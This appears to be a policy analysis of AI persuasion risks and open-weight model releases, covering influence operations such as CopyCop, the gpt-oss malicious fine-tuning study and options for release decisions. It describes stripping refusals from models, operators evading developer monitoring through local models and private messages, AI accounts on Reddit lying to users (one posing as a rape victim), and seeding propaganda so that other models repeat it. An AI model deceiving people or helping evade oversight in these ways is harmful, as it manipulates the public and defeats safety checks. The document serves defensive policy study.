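CopyCop is the best-documented operation that appears to run altered open-weight models itself. Recorded Future considers this very likely, and its findings support earlier reporting by the Washington Post. According to the Post and the US Treasury, Russia's military intelligence agency helped pay for the servers. John Mark Dougan, who allegedly operates CopyCop's websites, said in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles so that he could fine-tune Western models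 on Russian narratives, which would go beyond removing the models' refusals.

If Recorded Future is right, CopyCop's operators got around both the restraint trained into the model and its developer's monitoring. The model helped CopyCop start publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its effect on the public is less clear, and there is no evidence that its rewritten articles changed many opinions. Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks, but attributes its reach to targeted fakes, such as videos of supposed whistleblowers, and to the influencers who promoted them. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news.

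The Chinese case is weaker evidence about open-weight models but more revealing about refusals. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by this user mentioned experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which OpenAI couldn't confirm. Nothing indicates that anyone had to remove refusals from those models first.

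So ChatGPT's refusal held, but the campaign went ahead anyway. It achieved very little. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In the earlier formula, existing tools were good enough to make *b* high, but the lack of an audience kept *c* low.

### The case that laboratory effects do not carry over

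In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models can change minds in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

Campaigns also have to pay to reach people, which limits how much AI can save them. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That might decide a close race, but it is a much smaller change than one would expect from the low price of generating text.

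The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that some researchers considered distribution the main bottleneck for AI manipulation of public opinion. The 2026 edition adds that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in an experiment, which may make people slower to change their beliefs. It also notes that competing views could limit the influence of any one source. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive models, some of their effects might cancel out.

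Operators also work hard to gain trust. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon wrote a report on building Facebook personas with believable daily lives, and the Burke Institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. They evidently didn't think a good argument would be enough to persuade people if it came from a stranger.

In October 2026, the research organization Forethought published a broader assessment, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch estimates that current AI is between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include deception, relationship-building and mass influence. The experiments point to a higher level. But Linch, while acknowledging moderate uncertainty, gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion has had less impact and reach in the world than professional-level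 skill would suggest.

This estimate combines two explanations that need to be separated when setting a capability threshold. AI persuasion could be rare because models are bad at it, or because operators lack audiences and haven't used the models well. Only the first would justify giving a model a lower capability score. Linch accepts that experiments and real-world use may both fail to bring out latent ability, so the estimate is more useful for forecasting near-term harm than for measuring what a model can do.

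Field results are closer to laboratory results when people are already willing to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used as the basis for one of its tests. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, whereas OpenAI's raters had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th. The accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Linch thinks this makes the study more realistic, since malicious operators would lie too. The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the lying helped. People who post on ChangeMyView invite strangers to argue with them, which few voters do.

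The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another example, an estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. Complaint handlers have to read the complaints they receive, and the men who clicked on Date Bait's advertisements had chosen to talk. Persuasive skill seems to carry over from the laboratory reasonably well when the audience is already paying attention, and much less well when the operator first has to find an audience.

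### Private conversations and borrowed audiences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that real-world use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread. It finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is common or more effective than human-written content. Investigations by AI companies found little sign that people widely shared such AI content, and only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure can't include AI text that nobody recognized or private conversations with chatbots.

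Finding no large effect is reassuring only to the extent that investigators would have noticed one. Let *d* be the chance that they would have noticed a large effect if it existed. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a large effect that went unnoticed by 1 − *d*. Suppose the odds were even at first. If *d* is 0.9, as it might be for an enormous public campaign, the probability of such an effect falls from 50% to about 9%. If *d* is 0.2, as it might be for private conversations, it falls only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding nothing can be much stronger evidence in some settings than in others.

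Investigators have relied heavily on operators' mistakes and their use of hosted services. OpenAI found the Burke Institute because its operators used ChatGPT for promotional posts. It learned of the Chinese teams' local models because someone wanted help editing reports. Meta provided the lead that exposed No Bell, and CopyCop left stray model output in its articles. An operator who used a good open-weight model, proofread the results and sent only private messages would avoid most of these risks of detection. Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers to testing, offers little protection against such an operator.

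An influence operation could decide a very close election with an effect too small for any opinion poll to detect. In the earlier hypothetical election with 10 million voters, the operator shifted the margin by only 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points.

A persuasive model might also find its audience among a company's existing users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, up from 200 million a year earlier, and that companion apps had attracted tens of millions of users. Companies have begun placing sponsored content in chatbot conversations and using AI sales agents. People start many of these conversations themselves, so whoever controls the chatbot doesn't have to compete for their attention the way a fake account on X does.

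Propagandists can try to reach this audience without having a persuasive model of their own. Recorded Future warns that operators are publishing large amounts of pro-Russian material partly so that AI companies' models will absorb it and repeat it to users. Dougan has openly called this a goal.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could take over some of the distribution. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon had already asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. But extra accounts don't guarantee extra readers, and platforms can automate their defenses too. A company with loyal users could more plausibly reach a large audience than many new accounts could.

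These possibilities make the lack of visible impact less reassuring, but they are not evidence of hidden impact. Someone who predicts a catastrophe from private persuasion still has to show why people would act on what a chatbot told them.

### What the field record can test

Field evidence supports the claim that models make covert campaigns cheaper and help criminals take money from individuals. These harms are far below the level that frontier frameworks define as severe. If Date Bait took in $5,000 a day, an illustrative figure for the scammers' "thousands", it would make about $1.8 million a year. Roughly 550 operations of that size would together make $1 billion in a year, the amount that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires from a single incident.

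The record is also evidence against the claim that present models let any small group sway a country by posting on social media. Many operators have tried, some with government money, and most of the operations investigators have described reached few people. The most serious political event in these reports is Romania's cancellation of its presidential election in December 2024 after fears of Russian interference. Recorded Future cites it as an example of the damage Russian networks can do, but does not connect it to a persuasive model. A country can also cancel an election over suspected interference without anyone establishing how many votes the interference changed.

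The same record can't be used to test claims about much more persuasive models. CopyCop probably used a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters, so its limited success is weak evidence of what the best open-weight models could do now, let alone what a model that met OpenAI's old Critical standard could do. Public posts also can't show what would happen if a chatbot spent months befriending voters for a hidden sponsor, or talked a defense minister into a disastrous decision. A developer setting a threshold for those harms has to rely on experiments and on its own judgment about how far their results generalize.

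## How persuasion has figured in decisions to release model weights

In February 2019, almost five years before publishing its first safety framework, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest of the four versions, partly because propagandists might use the larger ones. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) also mentions the fear that GPT-2 would make disinformation campaigns much cheaper. OpenAI released one larger version in May, another in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

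GPT-2 had no trained refusals for anyone to remove, so the release decision depended on what the model could do. OpenAI and outside researchers spent the nine months testing this. Two researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and asked people whether the result was credible. Hand-picked stories seemed credible about 66% of the time when they came from the second-smallest version and about 75% of the time when they came from the two largest, which was statistically similar to the result for the real newspaper. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less in credibility than the middle two did, so the last release probably gave propagandists little new capability.

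Testing credibility was not quite a test of persuasion, because a reader can find a story credible without changing any opinion. But OpenAI did consider how other people could adapt the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could be trained to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognize.

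OpenAI watched public forums for misuse and found a few explicit plans but no campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of observed campaigns is also weak evidence that withholding the largest version prevented anything, since propagandists could already experiment with the smaller ones. By November the delay had lost much of its purpose because other people could build similar models, and one group of students had already published theirs.

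### gpt-oss and the worst-case study

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it had a much better method for testing open models, but its list of dangers no longer included persuasion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the larger model toward misuse to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.

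The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

| | Biology | Hacking |
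|---|---|---|
| Further training | Web browsing and expert data | Practice on 264 security challenges |
| Effect | Large gains on several tests, partly because the refusals disappeared | Small gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Worse on every internal test but one | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Often the best, but usually with a close rival | No comparison |

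The model that OpenAI published scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered models did not reach the High threshold in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. Their results contributed to the decision to publish.

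The comparisons have some weaknesses. OpenAI did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same malicious training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not download. That comparison helps show that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, since o3 was too, but it does not show what attackers could already do. Like Tse and colleagues, the researchers warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of open releases.

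Light filtering of the training data made little visible difference. OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biology text for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported better results with a much more thorough filter.

OpenAI did not test the model for persuasion. The researchers started from the framework's three tracked categories and explained that they skipped self-improvement because the model was far from the High threshold and they doubted that fine-tuning would bring it much closer. They did not explain leaving out persuasion, because OpenAI had removed it from the tracked categories four months earlier.

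OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) comes closest to addressing persuasion in its refusal scores. When testers used known jailbreaks to request abuse, disinformation or hateful content, the larger model answered safely 99.3% of the time. It scored 99.6% on a combined measure for hateful content that included extremist propaganda. Wallace and colleagues criticize other developers for relying on scores like these, which have "one key flaw: they study the *released* version of the model". Their criticism applies equally to OpenAI's disinformation scores.

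OpenAI could have roughly checked how persuasive gpt-oss was with little extra work. It had already made a version that hardly ever refused, and until that spring it had used ChangeMyView and MakeMePay to test its hosted models. It could have run the altered model through both tests and compared its results with those of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, as it did for biology. A worst-case study would have been harder, because training a model to persuade works best with conversations in which researchers have measured how far people changed their minds. OpenAI may have expected gpt-oss to be no more persuasive than its rivals, and it may have been right, but it did not test this.

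OpenAI was in some ways more thorough in testing for propaganda risks in 2019 than in 2025. In 2019, it let outsiders fine-tune a weak model on extremist writing before it published the largest version. When it published a far more capable model in 2025, the only propaganda result it reported was how often the model refused such requests.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. It is a 30-billion-parameter model that, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), suits personal assistants and other private uses on people's own machines. Such an assistant has its user's attention and perhaps their trust, and no AI company can see the conversations. An app maker could exploit this to steer users, so it would have been sensible to test the model's ability to persuade.

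Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control under the heading of preparedness, and describes training the model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier model whose weights Meta kept private, assesses the same three areas for preparedness. Meta's 2025 framework covered only weapons and hacking, so the company has since added loss of control but not persuasion.

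Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE reported that he promised more open releases, asked the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to them, and said that Meta's board would be able to define safety criteria for the company's AI. The board could add persuasion to those criteria without waiting for a regulator.

The French company Mistral offered a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and needs a powerful server, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the license lets people train it further. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

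That refusal rate has the same weakness as OpenAI's scores for disinformation, and it covers hacking rather than manipulation. Under the EU code, Mistral would have to assess manipulation if Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk. According to news.at, the model's classification is unclear from the company's documents. If Mistral published no assessment, that would not show it had skipped one, since signatories don't have to publish their full results.

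Mistral has a commercial reason to publicize its model's hacking ability, because a high score attracts customers who defend computer networks. In ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company argues that refusals in closed models hinder security staff, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. Mistral reported that its model solved 93% of one set of security exercises, while two leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Refusals can also hinder defensive work on persuasion. A fact-checker training a propaganda detector, for example, needs samples of propaganda and can't get them from a model that refuses to write any. But few companies would want to advertise how well their model manipulates people.

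Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese open models that beat Mistral's preview on an index of general ability, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Of the companies behind these models, Z.AI is the most relevant to persuasion, because the framework it wrote with Concordia AI includes large-scale persuasion among the risks that would suspend a release. However, it is unclear whether Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 for that risk, and even less clear what rule, if any, Xiaomi applied.

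The index doesn't compare how persuasive the models are, so it can't show whether Mistral's release added any risk. Open weights let outsiders run that comparison, but if the result is alarming, the developer will learn of it too late to keep the weights private.

### The case for openness

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed open weights for the White House in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and advised the government to monitor the risks. The large persuasion experiments with frontier models came later, so the review's conclusion did not reflect them.

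*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the stronger claim that restrictions can increase the danger. Part of its argument is that they would take access away from most governments, which can't train a leading model but can download one and adapt it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that advanced AI needs. A health ministry could use a downloaded model to write vaccine messages in Swahili without sending its data abroad. The same access helped CopyCop, which used a downloaded model to start publishing in Swahili.

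The paper also predicts that people who can't get models openly will turn to unmonitored channels. It cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involved withholding a model's weights. The argument is simpler for persuasion, because an operator who can't download one developer's model will download another's.

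The paper's remaining argument is that restricting weights "misses the target" because hosted fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, as it did with GPT-4o even though OpenAI screened customers' data. Screening will probably work even less well against someone who wants a more persuasive model, because the training data can be as harmless as the truthful arguments Chang and colleagues used.

OpenAI could add a check that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data by testing each altered model for persuasion before the customer can use it, and refusing to serve any that fail. Nobody can impose this check on a downloaded model. The weakness of hosted fine-tuning is therefore a good reason to examine it more closely, but not to examine open releases less.

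*The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies a gap in European regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals takes far too little computing power to qualify. The original developer's assessment may therefore be the last one the law requires, which makes it more important that the developer tests what the model can do after someone else has altered it.

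The paper proposes controls built into AI chips instead of restrictions on weights. These would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and require regular checks that the hardware still follows the rules. They might help govern the training of new frontier models, but they would do little about persuasion. A propagandist can remove a model's refusals with far too little computing power to appear in the proposed record, and can run a small model on an ordinary computer. The paper's table of threats lists weapons and hacking as examples of large-scale misuse, but not persuasion.

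### The four options applied to one release

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a 30-billion-parameter assistant. As shipped, it refuses 97% of requests for propaganda. The developer removes the refusals, trains the assistant to persuade, and recruits 3,600 people for a trial. A third of them read cards that argue one side, a third talk to the altered assistant, and a third talk to the most persuasive open model already available, altered in the same way.

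Compared with the cards, the new assistant gets 14 more people in every 100 to sign a petition, and the existing model gets 11 more. Each difference between groups has a margin of error of about 4 points. If each participant costs $10, the trial costs $36,000, plus the cost of retraining both models. (All these figures are invented, apart from the margin of error, which follows from the size of the groups.)

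| Option | What it requires | Main cost | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking threshold of 10 points | The trial, then withholding the weights | Everyone loses local use of the model | Misuse of this model, but not of the existing one |
| Tracked category | The trial and a record of the results | The trial | Nothing immediately, but the next model has a baseline |
| Disclosure requirement | Publishing the method and the results | Propagandists learn which model to download | Nothing directly, but outsiders can prepare |
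| Limit on the form of release | Hosting the model first and reviewing the results before publication | Delay for people who need to run it themselves | Unmonitored use during the delay |

The blocking threshold has the largest downside, and in this example it may achieve very little. The new assistant's estimated advantage over the existing model is 3 points, but it could be anywhere from −1 to 7. A propagandist who can't get the new assistant will use the existing model and might do just as well. If no comparable open model existed, the same decision would deny propagandists the full 14 points. A blocking threshold therefore does the most good when it stops the first model to reach a given level and when every developer adopts it. Otherwise, the most cautious company withholds its model and propagandists use a competitor's.

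A tracked category would require little more of this developer than running the trial, and the release could go ahead. The developer could then compare its next model with this one. If the next model scored 25 on the same test, the developer would know that something had changed. But under a tracked category, a developer could record higher scores year after year and keep publishing weights.

The effect of a disclosure requirement depends on its wording. If the rule required only safety results, the developer could publish the 97% refusal rate and omit the 14 points. A better rule would require the developer to publish results from a test without refusals and a comparison with existing models. Election officials and social media companies could then prepare for cheaper and more persuasive campaigns. Publishing the score might also attract propagandists, although they could learn the same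 thing by trying the model. OpenAI dealt with a similar worry about gpt-oss by describing its malicious training only in general terms and keeping the altered weights private.

Of these options, only hosting the model first reduces risk for a while without giving up the open release. Precedents include GPT-2's nine-month delay and Mistral's 23-day preview. Three weeks might be long enough for a trial like this one, but not for checking whether its effects last a month. The developer also has to use the delay, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it studied misuse and gave other researchers samples of GPT-2's writing so that they could build detectors. A developer that only waits will learn something about the people who misuse its hosted service, but nothing about those who are waiting for the weights.

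The delay would burden some users. A clinic that can't legally send patient records to an outside company, for example, would have to do without the assistant until the weights came out. The developer should therefore decide at the start what would end the delay, such as a follow-up trial in which the new assistant has no clear advantage over models people can already download. Otherwise, it could release the weights on the planned date whatever the trial found, or keep postponing it without having to explain why.
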